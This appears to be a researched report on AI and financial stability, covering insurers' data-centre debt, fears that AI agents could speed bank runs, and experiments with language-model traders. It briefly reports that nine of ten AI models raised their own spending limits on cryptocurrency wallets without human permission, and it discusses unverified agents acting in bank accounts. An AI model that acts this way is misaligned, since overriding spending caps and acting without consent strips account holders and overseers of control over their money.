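The NAIC cannot use this power to correct smaller errors. If an agency rates a loan BBB− and the NAIC would rate it BB, the gap is only two notches, but the loan moves from investment grade to high yield and the proper capital charge is twice as large. If most data-centre ratings were two notches too high, the industry would be short of capital and the NAIC could not override any of those ratings.

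### Offshore reinsurance

A life insurer can pass some of its annuity obligations to a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. The reinsurer is often an affiliate in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands. It receives either assets to match the obligations or a claim on assets that stay with the first insurer. It holds capital under its own country's rules.

Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of annuities and holds $800 million of capital against them, or 8%. It transfers $6 billion of the annuities to an affiliate that has to hold only 5%. The group's required capital falls by $180 million, enough to support another $2.25 billion of annuities at 8%. The group can then lend more to data centres without raising money from shareholders.

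In *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?*, Berry (2026) reports concern that state regulators cannot properly see these arrangements or tell whether the insurers have set aside enough for claims. She counts captives, subsidiaries that an insurer sets up to reinsure its own business, among the arrangements. Retirement Income Journal calls the combination of an annuity seller, an affiliated asset manager and a reinsurer the "Bermuda Triangle".

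Offshore reinsurers can still be strictly regulated. The European Union accepts Bermuda's insurance rules as equivalent to its own, and US regulators often require reinsurers to keep assets in trust for American customers. But the saver's contract is with the US insurer, which must pay even if the reinsurer fails. If both companies belong to the same group and hold the same kind of data-centre loans, the reinsurer is most likely to fail when the insurer needs it.

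### What the Barclays estimates imply

If insurers owned 15% of the $1.1 trillion of public debt in the Fed's estimate, they would hold about $165 billion, or 1.5% of their total assets. That figure is probably too high for public debt, because "data-centre credit" is a narrower category than the Fed's, which also covers chips and other infrastructure. But it leaves out private loans, where life insurers are especially active.

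If life insurers own 85% of a deal, that matters more to an insurer that wants to sell, because the investors who know the deal best and would normally bid for it are other life insurers. In a bad year for data centres, those insurers would probably be trying to sell too.

Athene's figure gives its holdings relative to its surplus, so it is easy to calculate how much of the surplus a given loss would use up. The last column below assumes Athene starts with assets of 12 times its surplus, a round number chosen only for illustration.

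| Loss on digital infrastructure | Share of surplus lost | Assets per dollar of surplus afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.25% | $12.60 |
| 10% | 10.5% | $13.30 |
| 20% | 21% | $14.90 |
| 30% | 31.5% | $17.10 |

A 10% loss would be severe for investment-grade debt. Even if lenders recovered only 36 cents on the dollar, as they did at WorldCom, about a sixth of Athene's holdings would have to default to cause a loss that large. If lenders recovered 70 cents, a third would have to default. Athene would also keep earning money on its other investments, and it would have time to rebuild its surplus if the defaults came over several years.

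Downgrades could do damage much sooner. If all the holdings were rated BBB, Athene would have to hold capital against them equal to 1.6% of its surplus. If they were downgraded to B, that would rise to 10%. The increase would use up nearly as much of Athene's spare capital as a 10% loss, even if every borrower kept paying.

It is also unclear how much capital is available to absorb losses. If the 105% figure compares the whole group's holdings with the surplus of its US insurers alone, it overstates the danger, because capital in Athene's Bermuda companies would absorb part of any loss.

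Besides AI projects, "digital infrastructure" normally includes mobile-phone masts, fibre networks, undersea cables and the older data centres where companies keep email and payroll systems. A fall in demand for AI would have little effect on phone masts. If AI projects made up half of Athene's digital-infrastructure holdings, a 10% loss on those projects would cost it 5.25% of its surplus.

The category also leaves out some AI risk. An insurer's ordinary corporate bonds may include those of Oracle, or of a utility that built power lines for a data centre. *Insurance Themes*, by Voya, which manages investments for insurers, describes how one insurer could own Meta's shares, its bonds, debt from its data centre and a loan for its chips. A different investment team might have bought each of these, without anyone noticing how much of the insurer's money depended on Meta.

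Barclays has its own stake in the market. In late October it was seeking default protection on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt, according to *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026). An insurer that sells such protection takes on the risk of the loans without owning them, so estimates of insurers' holdings would not include that risk. However, banks usually buy credit protection from property and casualty insurers, whose leverage the Fed considers historically low.

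### What the Fed measures at life insurers

Leverage at the largest life insurers was already high in November 2025, when the Federal Reserve's *3. Leverage in the Financial Sector* placed it in the top quarter of its historical range. A year later, the Board still described it as historically high, according to 樊.

The Federal Reserve's May 2026 chapter defines the measure as an insurer's assets divided by its capital. It excludes separate accounts, where customers bear the investment risk, and accumulated gains and losses that have not yet been counted in profit. For example, an insurer with $250 billion of assets and $25 billion of capital, after $5 billion of unrealised losses on its bonds, has a plain ratio of 10. The Board adds the $5 billion back to capital and gets 8.3. This adjustment keeps ordinary movements in interest rates from distorting the series, but it also means that a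 fall in the market price of data-centre bonds would barely change the ratio until the insurer recognised a credit loss.

The sample is the ten largest publicly traded insurers. Athene and Global Atlantic are subsidiaries of Apollo and KKR and have no listed common shares of their own, so the measure may leave out the two companies that worry analysts most.

The Board also wrote in May that life insurers had steadily bought more risky and illiquid assets over the past decade and had helped private credit expand. In November it listed life insurers among the investors in the riskier slices of data-centre financing, which included equity as well as debt, EconoTimes reports. The press accounts don't include a Board figure for the insurers' share, so they offer no official number to compare with the Barclays estimates.

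### Average exposure and concentration

Insurers reply that their average exposure is small. Private credit was about 10% of US life insurers' total assets at the end of 2025, and AI debt is only part of that. Other measures of their private or hard-to-sell investments give very different percentages:

| What the analyst counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit, as a share of total assets (Barclays) | About 10% | PYMNTS |
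| The same, at some insurers with private-equity ties | More than 15% | PYMNTS |
| The most illiquid credit, as a share of fixed-income investments (Moody's) | 20% | Bloomberg |
| Private placement bonds, as a share of all bonds | 23.4% | S&P Global |
| "Private lending", undefined | About 35% | AllMind |

The first two rows come from an analysis reported by the Financial Times and summarised in PYMNTS's *Insurance Sector’s Private Credit Ties Has Investors Concerned*. Bloomberg's *US Life Insurers Held $807 Billion of Highly Illiquid Credit* (2026) gives the figure from Moody's, the rating agency, which covers debt that is privately rated, has no outside rating or has no observable market price. The last row, from the automated news service AllMind, is the least reliable.

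None of these figures measures AI debt, but three of the sources show private holdings growing. The Moody's share was 18% a year earlier, the S&P Global share was 18.3% in 2021, and Barclays found that private credit grew by more than a fifth in 2025. Private credit at Athene and Global Atlantic grew faster, by about 30%, according to a Moody's analysis that Private Equity Wire describes. Nearly 10% of the private credit in that analysis was rated below investment grade.

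The two sides in this argument often describe the same holding differently, one as a share of the insurer's surplus and the other as a share of its assets. If an insurer's assets are 12 times its surplus, holdings that sound reckless at 105% of surplus sound modest at less than 9% of assets. The share of surplus better indicates whether the insurer could fail, since losses come out of surplus, while the share of assets better indicates how well diversified it is.

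After investors had started betting against insurers' shares, Barclays thought that worries about the insurers' private credit were probably overdone, AllMind reports. This is consistent with the bank's data-centre estimates, because a sector can be sound on average even if a few companies have too much money in one industry.

Insurers also point to the tenants whose rent repays the debt. A 15-year lease with Microsoft or Amazon is about as safe as any company's promise to pay, and a lender with first claim on that rent can expect payment even if the developer goes bankrupt. This is a strong argument for senior debt backed by a long lease with a rich tenant, but a much weaker one for the riskier slices on the Fed's list or for loans that depend on a start-up.

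The debt also depends on the same few companies. Officials at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in March 2026 that off-balance-sheet deals "strengthen links between hyperscalers and non-bank investors" (Insurance Journal, *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks*, 2026). An insurer with loans to 20 data centres may be less diversified than it thinks if five hyperscalers rent all of them, because repayment then depends on those five companies.

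### Could an insurer be forced to sell?

A life insurer that can hold its loans until they mature can wait out a market panic that would ruin a hedge fund, because it does not need to find a buyer. State accounting rules also help, since the insurer normally records a sound bond near its purchase price even when the market price falls.

The argument is strongest for annuities that pay an income for life, which customers usually cannot cash in, and weaker for multiyear guaranteed annuities. If an insurer uses seven-year annuities to fund a 15-year data-centre loan, it has to replace that money at least once, and possibly twice, before the loan is due. Customers can also leave early by paying a surrender charge. A 7% charge would deter most people who wanted a slightly better rate, but not someone who thought the insurer was about to fail.

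Withdrawals would build up over weeks or months, more slowly than in a bank run. An insurer that needed cash would first sell its Treasuries and public corporate bonds, because it could sell them quickly. Its other assets would be harder to sell and value, so the customers who had stayed would have more reason to leave.

The sales could also hurt other investors. The Chicago Fed's *Assessing Life Insurers’ Interconnectedness Through Corporate Credit Investments* (2026) cites research which found that insurers with similar portfolios were more likely to sell the same corporate bonds in the 2008 crisis, which amplified the price movements. Insurers have since moved money from public bonds into private ones. They are less likely to sell data-centre loans at fire-sale prices, since there is hardly any market for them, but they would have to sell more of their other assets instead.

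Regulators want to know more about what the insurers own. The US Treasury convened American and foreign insurance regulators in 2026 to discuss private credit, and the NAIC's president, Scott White, made transparency in life insurers' portfolios a priority for the year, according to Insurance Business' *US life insurers' private credit push is creating liquidity and concentration risks*.

### Who pays when a life insurer fails

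When a life insurer fails, a state court puts it into liquidation rather than ordinary bankruptcy. Guaranty associations in the states where it sold policies take over the contracts or pay the claims up to a limit, which for annuities is $250,000 per person in most states. The associations keep no large fund for this and collect the money afterwards from the other life insurers in their states.

Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, argues that this amounts to a bailout arranged in advance. In his account, private-equity firms dump bad loans, including loans to AI companies, on the life insurers they own. If an insurer fails, the private-equity firm has already earned its fees, and the guaranty system pays the savers.

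Suppose an insurer owes savers $100 billion, has $8 billion of surplus, and loses $12 billion on data centres. The loss wipes out the owner's $8 billion and leaves the insurer $4 billion short, but the owner does not have to put in more money. The guaranty associations cover most of the shortfall by charging other insurers, including some that never lent to a data centre. Many states let those insurers deduct much of the charge from their state taxes over several years, so taxpayers bear part of the loss without any legislature having voted to spend the money.

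Dayen is right that the system spreads losses to people who had no part in the decisions. It also reduces the pressure on insurers to invest carefully, because a saver with $200,000 in an annuity has little reason to ask how the insurer invests it.

The word "bailout" fits less well in other respects. The insurer's owner gets nothing from the guaranty associations and loses its whole investment, unlike the shareholders of the big banks that the US government rescued in 2008. The associations also cover savers only up to a limit. In a state with a $250,000 limit, a saver with a $400,000 annuity would have to claim the other $150,000 from what the insurer had left. In the example, the insurer still has $96 billion of assets for $100 billion of promises, so that saver might lose about $6,000.

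The guaranty system has handled isolated failures of this kind before. It would have more trouble if several large annuity sellers failed at once because of the same data-centre loans, since each failure would leave fewer healthy insurers to pay for the others. States also cap what guaranty associations can collect from each insurer in a year, often at around 2% of its premiums, so raising the money might take many years.

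## Whether AI agents could cause faster bank runs

Bank customers can usually withdraw deposits the same day without charge, while worried savers may have to pay a surrender charge to leave a life insurer. In his Milan speech, Barr warned that AI agents could withdraw deposits so quickly that a bank run would take only minutes. This is possible but unlikely soon, because there is little sign yet that many people let software move their savings, and nearly all consumer accounts are within the federal insurance limit. Companies' large uninsured balances are a more plausible source of trouble.

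### What Barr fears and what banks already see

*Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) quotes Barr as observing that customers once had to make transfers themselves. He said AI agents "could instantaneously detect yield differentials or stability signals" and move the money without being asked. A yield differential is a better interest rate at another bank, and a stability signal could be a fall in the bank's share price or a rumour about its losses. This might cause "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for the bank to raise cash or for regulators to step in.

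That is a forecast, but Barr also said that big banks, which he did not name, have already found AI agents trying to operate consumers' accounts. The banks could not verify that the agents were genuine, that the customers had consented or that the actions matched their instructions.

The headline of Charles's article goes further than Barr did. An agent that a bank cannot verify may still have its owner's permission, for instance if the owner gave it a password, and its attempt to act in an account may fail. Speakers at a banking conference in June described the same difficulty, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The bank has to decide whether to trust a login that may come from the customer's own agent.

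The unverified agents are mainly a fraud problem. They are weak evidence for the bank-run scenario, which depends on agents that customers have authorised and that work as intended. Reuters treated the two problems separately, reporting Barr's concern that even legitimate agents could accelerate runs.

### Why a sound bank can suffer a run

The standard explanation of bank runs comes from a 1983 paper by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000 in a bank. The bank keeps $20,000 in cash and lends out $80,000, which borrowers will repay with interest in two years. If the bank had to sell those loans today, it would get only $40,000.

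In a normal year, 20 of the 100 depositors need their money. The bank pays them from its cash, and the other 80 wait and earn interest. But if all 100 ask at once, the bank can raise only $60,000. The first 60 people in the queue are paid in full and the last 40 get nothing.

Each depositor therefore does best to wait if the others wait, but to get out before them if they run. Whichever outcome depositors expect can happen because they expect it, even though the bank's loans are equally good in both cases. Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, because the last 40 people would get their money anyway.

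In this model, all the depositors choose at the same moment, so it explains why a run can happen but not how quickly. Rajan and Ruaño (2026) similarly argue in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* that the standard theory offers little guidance on how beliefs spread in real time. They built a simulation with language models as the depositors. The simulated banks pay out cash first, then sell assets at a discount, and can process only a limited number of withdrawals at once.

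Agents could also make people quicker to leave a bank by reducing the effort of moving their money. Suppose a customer has $400,000 in one account, of which $150,000 is uninsured. If the bank has a 1% chance of failing, and uninsured depositors would lose a tenth of their uninsured money, the customer's expected loss is $150. At a 0.1% chance, it is $15. Few people would spend an afternoon opening a new account to avoid losing $15, but an agent might do it routinely. A bank whose customers all had such agents could lose deposits over doubts that people would have ignored.

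### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had about $173 billion of deposits at the end of 2022, 94% of them uninsured. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its profits did not yet include about $15 billion of losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion of capital. Depositors had a real reason to worry, unlike those in the Diamond-Dybvig example.

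On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, a figure the consultancy Datos Insights cites in *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking’s Trust Infrastructure*. By the following morning, when regulators closed the bank, customers had asked for about $100 billion more, bringing the total to more than four-fifths of its deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual, a larger bank that failed in 2008, lost $16.7 billion in deposits in its last ten days.

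The customers did this with phones and online banking, without AI agents. Many were technology start-ups that shared investors, and some of those investors told them to leave the bank. Few banks have such closely connected customers. Agents that all responded to the same news could conceivably produce a similar effect among customers who have never met.

Weak rules contributed too. *Written testimony of Simon Johnson* (2025), by the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, points out that changes in 2019 exempted banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size from several requirements. The bank did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, which makes large banks hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. It could also ignore unrealised losses when calculating its capital. More liquid assets would have helped, but a bank that prepares for 30 days of withdrawals may still be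 unable to meet them all in a single day.

The bank was also badly prepared to borrow. The Fed's review of the failure, which Barr led, found that the bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the Fed in 2022. It had plenty of bonds to offer as collateral but could not move enough of them to the right place in time.

### What a run in minutes would require

Barr's scenario rests on five premises:

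- Many depositors use AI agents.
- They allow the agents to move money.
- The agents react to the same signals at about the same time.
- Payment systems let the money leave.
- The bank cannot raise cash before its own runs out.

Even if agents only shortened a run from a day to three hours, that could be enough to bring down a bank.

In a 2026 survey by TD Bank, 55% of Americans said they used AI to help manage their finances, up from 10% a year earlier, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*. Such a steep rise may partly reflect a change in the survey. Those uses could also include asking a chatbot to plan a budget, which is very different from giving it control of a bank account.

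Some software already moves money. The brokerage Robinhood has launched trading by agents, and Charles reports that bots have made more than 138 million transactions through a payment system built by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. But that count does not show how much money moved, and cryptocurrency payments are not withdrawals from banks. Crosman (2026) reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia stand in the way of Meta's Muse, or any other agent, emptying consumers' accounts any time soon.

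Companies may let AI agents manage their money before families do. Corporate finance departments already use software to decide where to keep cash, so giving software more freedom would be a smaller step for them. An essay in the newsletter Fintech Takes describes hypothetical firms that let AI-powered software pay their invoices and manage their cash, with people stepping in only when necessary.

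Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told the trade publication Banking Dive to imagine that everyone had an agent with standing orders to withdraw "if you even hear a rumor that my bank is in trouble". Customers could choose different instructions, but most people leave default settings alone. If a few popular apps came with the same default, one false report could trigger withdrawals from millions of accounts.

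The best argument that agents would make panics worse is that a person "may pause, call the bank or wait for confirmation", as PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* puts it, while an automated tool may not. However, a good agent could check a rumour in seconds, find that it came from a parody account and confirm that insurance covers the whole balance. It might well be less likely than its owner to withdraw money in a panic. Agents like that would cause fewer runs on sound banks but faster runs on weak ones. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, because no panic has yet occurred in which many depositors had agents.

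Federal deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, with separate limits for some types of account. More than 99% of deposit accounts are within the limit, so most consumers' AI agents would gain nothing by withdrawing in a panic. Uninsured money made up more than 40% of domestic deposits in late 2022. It is mostly in a small number of large accounts, many of which belong to businesses.

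In May 2026, the Federal Reserve Board found that banks' reliance on uninsured deposits was "well below the peaks in 2022 and early 2023", according to the Federal Reserve's overview. The Federal Reserve's *Funding Risks* chapter adds that large banks held sound levels of easily sold assets. Both findings make a general wave of runs less likely, but a single bank could still depend on uninsured deposits as heavily as Silicon Valley Bank did, even when the industry average looks healthy.

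Congress could reduce the danger further by insuring larger business accounts. A House committee discussed higher limits for certain accounts in November 2025, but several members doubted the existing data were good enough to justify a change, according to Orrick's *U.S. House financial services committee holds hearing on deposit insurance* (2025).

AI agents could also make uninsured deposits rarer. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) describes tools that would move deposits between banks based on criteria the customer chooses, such as interest, safety or diversification. An agent that split $1 million equally among five banks would have $200,000 in each, all of it insured, so it would have no reason to join a run on any of them. The article nevertheless raises the possibility of much more frequent runs.

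Customers who want to pull their money out of a bank need another account to send it to, and many have only one bank. The IMF article suggests that identity checks may not stop an AI tool from opening a new account once the customer has uploaded the documents, though the new bank could still take time to approve it.

Limits on payments matter more. FedNow, the Fed's instant-payment service, works at all hours and has allowed payments of up to $10 million since November 2025. Banks can set lower limits for their own customers, and many member banks use the service only to receive money. The number of payments needed to withdraw $25 billion depends heavily on the limit:

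| Limit per payment | Payments needed to move $25 billion |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 5 million |
| $100,000 | 250,000 |
| $10 million | 2,500 |

A bank could slow a run by consumers a great deal by setting low limits on each payment and on each customer's daily total. Limiting companies this way would be harder because they need to make large payments for payroll and suppliers. If a bank let its biggest customers send $10 million at a time, about four payments a second would move $25 billion in ten minutes.

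### What speed alone changes

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of deposits and $10 billion of its own capital. It holds $20 billion of cash and $90 billion of loans and bonds. Its customers withdraw a quarter of their deposits at a steady pace, roughly as Silicon Valley Bank's customers did on 9 March 2023.

| | Over a ten-hour day | Over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals | $25 billion | $25 billion |
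| Cash at the start | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Cash the bank must raise | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Time before its cash runs out | 8 hours | 8 minutes |

The bank is equally solvent in both cases and needs the same $5 billion. It can probably raise the money in eight hours by borrowing from the Fed against bonds it has already pledged, or from other institutions with its Treasuries as collateral. If lenders advance 95 cents for each dollar of bonds, it must post about $5.3 billion of bonds. It ends the day with $75 billion of deposits, $5 billion of new debt and its capital intact.

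In eight minutes, the bank's staff might still be checking whether the withdrawals were genuine. The bank would stop paying while it still had $90 billion of assets. Customers who had not yet withdrawn would hear that others could not get their money, and the run would grow.

The speed of a run matters only when the run is within a certain range of sizes. Suppose this bank could raise $30 billion in a day but nothing in ten minutes. If customers want less than $20 billion, it can pay them at either speed. If they want more than $50 billion, it runs out of money either way. If they want an amount in between, it can pay them over a day but not in ten minutes. Silicon Valley Bank's customers wanted such a large share of their deposits that it would probably have failed even if they had taken a week to withdraw the money, unless something had changed their minds.

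But in a week, people can change their minds. The bank can publish its accounts, find a buyer or correct a false story, and the government can promise to protect depositors. In March 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and guaranteed all its deposits that Sunday. If a run spread to other banks within an hour, officials would not have a weekend to agree on a plan.

The share of deposits that agents control also matters. If 40% of the example bank's deposits are uninsured, agents would have to control more than 60% of that money to withdraw $25 billion of it. If they controlled a tenth, they could withdraw $4 billion in a few minutes, which the bank could easily pay. The greater danger would then come from other customers, who might see reports of the withdrawals and use their phones to take out their own money. That run would take hours, as it did in 2023.

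A bank could also gain time by suspending withdrawals, which Diamond and Dybvig considered. If the example bank knew that only $15 billion of the requests came from customers who needed the money, it could pay those and stop. In practice, it can't tell a company that must pay its staff tomorrow from one that is frightened. A four-hour pause might still be worth the harm, but it would confirm to everyone that the bank was short of cash.

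### Leaving for a better rate

Barr mentioned interest rates and signs of trouble in the same sentence, but they cause very different withdrawals. An agent that moves $10,000 to a bank paying 1 percentage point more earns its owner an extra $100 a year. It would move the money whether or not other customers left, and the move gives them little reason to follow. In a panic, by contrast, each withdrawal makes further withdrawals more likely.

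A gradual loss of deposits is a more certain threat to banks' profits than a sudden run. Deposits make up about two-thirds of US banks' liabilities and typically cost far less than the banks earn on their assets, according to *Assessing Bank Resilience to a Funding Shock* (2026), a Fed research note. Banks keep much of that advantage because customers don't bother to move their money. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* argues that AI agents will ignore brand loyalty and look for the best result.

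If the example bank had to pay half a percentage point more on all its deposits to keep them, its costs would rise by $500 million a year, almost half of the about $1.1 billion a bank of its size might earn. It would still have months to cut costs, raise the rates on its loans or find other funding. It could also stop the outflow by matching its rivals' rates, whereas in a panic a sudden offer of high rates might look desperate.

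A slow outflow can still lead to a panic. Silicon Valley Bank's deposits fell from $198 billion in March 2022 to $173 billion by the end of the year, as start-ups spent their cash and interest rates rose. The continuing outflow was one reason the bank sold bonds at a loss, which alarmed its customers. Rate-seeking agents would probably be most active when interest rates were rising, which is also when banks' bonds lose value.

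### The House hearing and the proposed remedies

The same danger came up in Congress 11 months before Barr's speech, at a House subcommittee hearing on bank capital rules on 11 December 2025. Johnson was a witness, along with four people from law firms and business groups, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Right-Sizing the U.S. Capital Framework* (2025). Foster, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised the prospect of runs at "the speed of AI rather than the speed of Internet gossip".

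Johnson replied that "it'll be seconds, not minutes, before the deposits run out the door", according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* (2025). An AI system wrote that summary and got two witnesses' names wrong, so the quotation may not be exact. In his written testimony, Johnson predicted only that runs would become faster and more varied as AI spread. His evidence was the run on Silicon Valley Bank, which shows how fast people can withdraw money but not how agents would behave.

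Foster raised the subject again in March 2026, when he said at another hearing that a run by personal agents "could happen in minutes", according to the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2026). American Banker's *Bank prudential regulators House testimony* quotes him telling the heads of the banking agencies on 4 June that agents would have shortened the 2023 run from 40 hours to "40 minutes or 40 seconds". The 40 hours is about right, counting from the bank's announcement to its closure, but the other two figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

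Johnson wants banks to fund themselves with more capital, which is their owners' money. The Systemic Risk Council, a private group that he co-chairs, recommends capital of at least 8% of assets. The example bank has about 9% and would still run out of cash in eight minutes, so capital alone is not enough. But more capital would make a run less likely to start, because depositors have less to fear from a bank that can absorb large losses. Citizen Portal reports broad agreement at the hearing that capital does not replace deposit insurance or access to cash. Johnson also asked regulators to study how AI-driven booms and busts would affect their models, which he said they had not yet done.

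Foster told Banking Dive that only the Fed could stop a run on a medium-sized bank, by lending to it against collateral through the discount window. He argued that the Fed could not do this with balance-sheet data that might be three months old. He wants banks to use standard open-source software that would show the Fed, at any moment, which assets each bank could pledge, so that it could respond even to a run that began "at 2 a.m. on a Sunday".

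Barr had made part of this case in early 2025, when he was still the Fed's vice chair for supervision. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr says supervisors need more data on deposit flows*, he called for real-time information on deposits and enough history to show whether a movement was unusual. For the example bank, fast lending would be the most direct remedy. If it had pledged $6 billion of bonds in advance and the Fed could lend against them automatically, eight minutes would be enough. The Fed would be lending before anyone had checked whether the bank was solvent, but the collateral would limit its losses.

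Barr called for AI agents to have strict authentication, "explicit consent verification for specific actions", technical controls on what they can do, and constraints based on both rules and values.

Authentication would help against the unverified agents that banks have already found, but it would do little to prevent a run, because an agent following its owner's orders would pass the check.

Requiring consent for each action would slow a run much more. If customers had to approve every large transfer on their phones, an agent could warn them at once, but the money wouldn't move until they approved. Some customers would be asleep or in meetings, and others would decide to keep their money in the bank. The run could still be as fast as the one in 2023, but it probably wouldn't happen in ten minutes. Agents would be less convenient, though, since many people would want one so that they didn't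 have to approve everything.

A technical limit on withdrawals could cap the damage directly. If 500,000 customers had agents and each agent could move no more than $10,000 a day, together they could withdraw at most $5 billion a day. The bank would have to enforce the limit itself, because a limit that an agent can change is of little use. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models were able to raise their own spending limits on cryptocurrency wallets from the company Circle without human permission, though he gives no details of the test.

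A rule-based constraint might forbid an agent from moving money in response to a single unconfirmed report. A values-based constraint would rely on training the model to follow broader principles, such as acting in its owner's interest and avoiding harm to others. Those two principles conflict in a bank run. Other depositors would be better off if everyone's agent waited, but a company with $10 million in a failing bank would want its agent to withdraw the money first, and would have good reason to replace an agent that waited.

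## Whether AI trading systems would all react alike

In his Milan speech, Barr also argued that traders who rely on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). A shared flaw or a manipulated input could then disrupt whole markets instead of costing one firm money.

Experiments partly support Barr. Language models copy other traders less than people do, but different models tend to respond alike to the same information, including false information. Nobody can yet check this against a real market because, as Barr said, generative AI is not widely used for autonomous trading. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this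 could change quickly.

A year earlier, Barr (2025) had warned in *AI and Central Banking* that profit-seeking algorithms might learn to collude without anyone telling them to. Unlike herding, collusion requires traders to coordinate, which they do to earn more than they could in a competitive market.

### Same model, same decision, same moment

Traders who use the same model can still make different decisions, or make the same decision but sell at different times. Suppose a chipmaker reports weak orders, and three funds use the same model to value its shares. The shares trade at $100, but the model values them at $90 for all three funds.

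- A hedge fund that owns the shares sells them within minutes.
- A pension fund also decides to sell, but spreads its sales over four weeks so as not to push the price down.
- A third fund has already sold the shares short. It waits for the price to reach $90 and then buys.

Only one of the three funds sells heavily that day, and the third fund's purchases help stop the fall. But funds with different models, or none, may all sell in the same hour because their lenders have made margin calls.

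A shared model can also do damage without herding. The European Central Bank examined this in a special feature in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. The feature found that the same technology could expose them to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, a faulty update could make one bank reject good borrowers, another block genuine payments and an asset manager misjudge its bonds, all at the same time. In the review's foreword, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić also wrote that heavy reliance on a few outside providers adds to operational risk.

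### Whether AI traders copy each other

In the best-known experiment, two Federal Reserve economists repeated a 2009 study of 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with four language models (Hansen and Lee, 2025). Their paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, defines herding more narrowly than Barr does, as ignoring private information to follow the crowd.

In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders act in turn, and each sees what earlier traders did and gets a private signal about the value that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50 and moves after each trade. Before each turn, traders state what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one, so the researchers can tell whether the signal affects their decisions.

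In one version, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed. In the other, the market maker who sets the price thinks a change is unlikely, so the price moves slowly and copying earlier traders can be profitable.

| Share of decisions | People, change known | AI, change known | People, change uncertain | AI, change uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
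| Followed it in one case, did not trade in the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Of which, followed the crowd | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The last row comes from slides that Hansen and Lee presented in June (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2026). It weakens the contrast, because the professionals hardly herded either. When they ignored their signals, they more often traded against the crowd or had no clear crowd to follow.

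The models avoided herding largely because they reasoned badly. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had stayed out, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that after a bad signal the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, so it was worth 30 and the model should sell. This ignored the evidence from the earlier purchases, which raised the expected value after a bad signal to 83, so the model should have bought.

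A trading firm would try to correct a mistake like that. Hansen and Lee told the models when it would be profitable to follow the crowd. The models then followed it in 47% of decisions in the uncertain version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. No real firm could give such exact advice, since nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right. Still, the result suggests that efforts to make the models more profitable might overcome their reluctance to herd.

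Another variation, relevant to Barr's fear of a shared flaw, changed the good signal from white to red and the bad signal from blue to green. Claude 3.5, one of four models in equal use, then got every decision backwards. The other three never made that error, so it affected only a quarter of all decisions. If all traders had used Claude 3.5, they would have bought on bad news and sold on good news. The newer Claude 3.7 coped with the change of colours, so better models may have fewer flaws of this kind.

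### Whether different models respond alike to the same news

Each trader in the game got a separate signal, so traders who followed their own information often acted differently. In a real market, most traders read the same company results, so agents that reliably act on their information would tend to act together. Hansen and Lee left the effects of widespread reliance on similar models to other researchers, although they speculated that AI might make reactions to news more varied.

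However, a September 2026 study suggests that AI trading systems could react alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. They then compared the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and true value could not explain. The more capable two models were, the more similar this part of their trading was. Whether the two came from the same company made no significant difference.

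If that is right, buying models from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to. For *N* models with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average trade is (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ². The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second does not. In the study, a single model had a variance of 0.021. With eight unrelated models, the average would have a variance of about 0.003. With the correlation the researchers found, it would be about 0.011, and adding more models could not bring it below 0.010.

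The link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest, because each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The scenarios also varied in recent price trends and analysts' views, which all the models could see, so some of the similarity may be sensible reactions to the same facts. That would be good for each trader's decisions but would still put their orders on the same side of the market.

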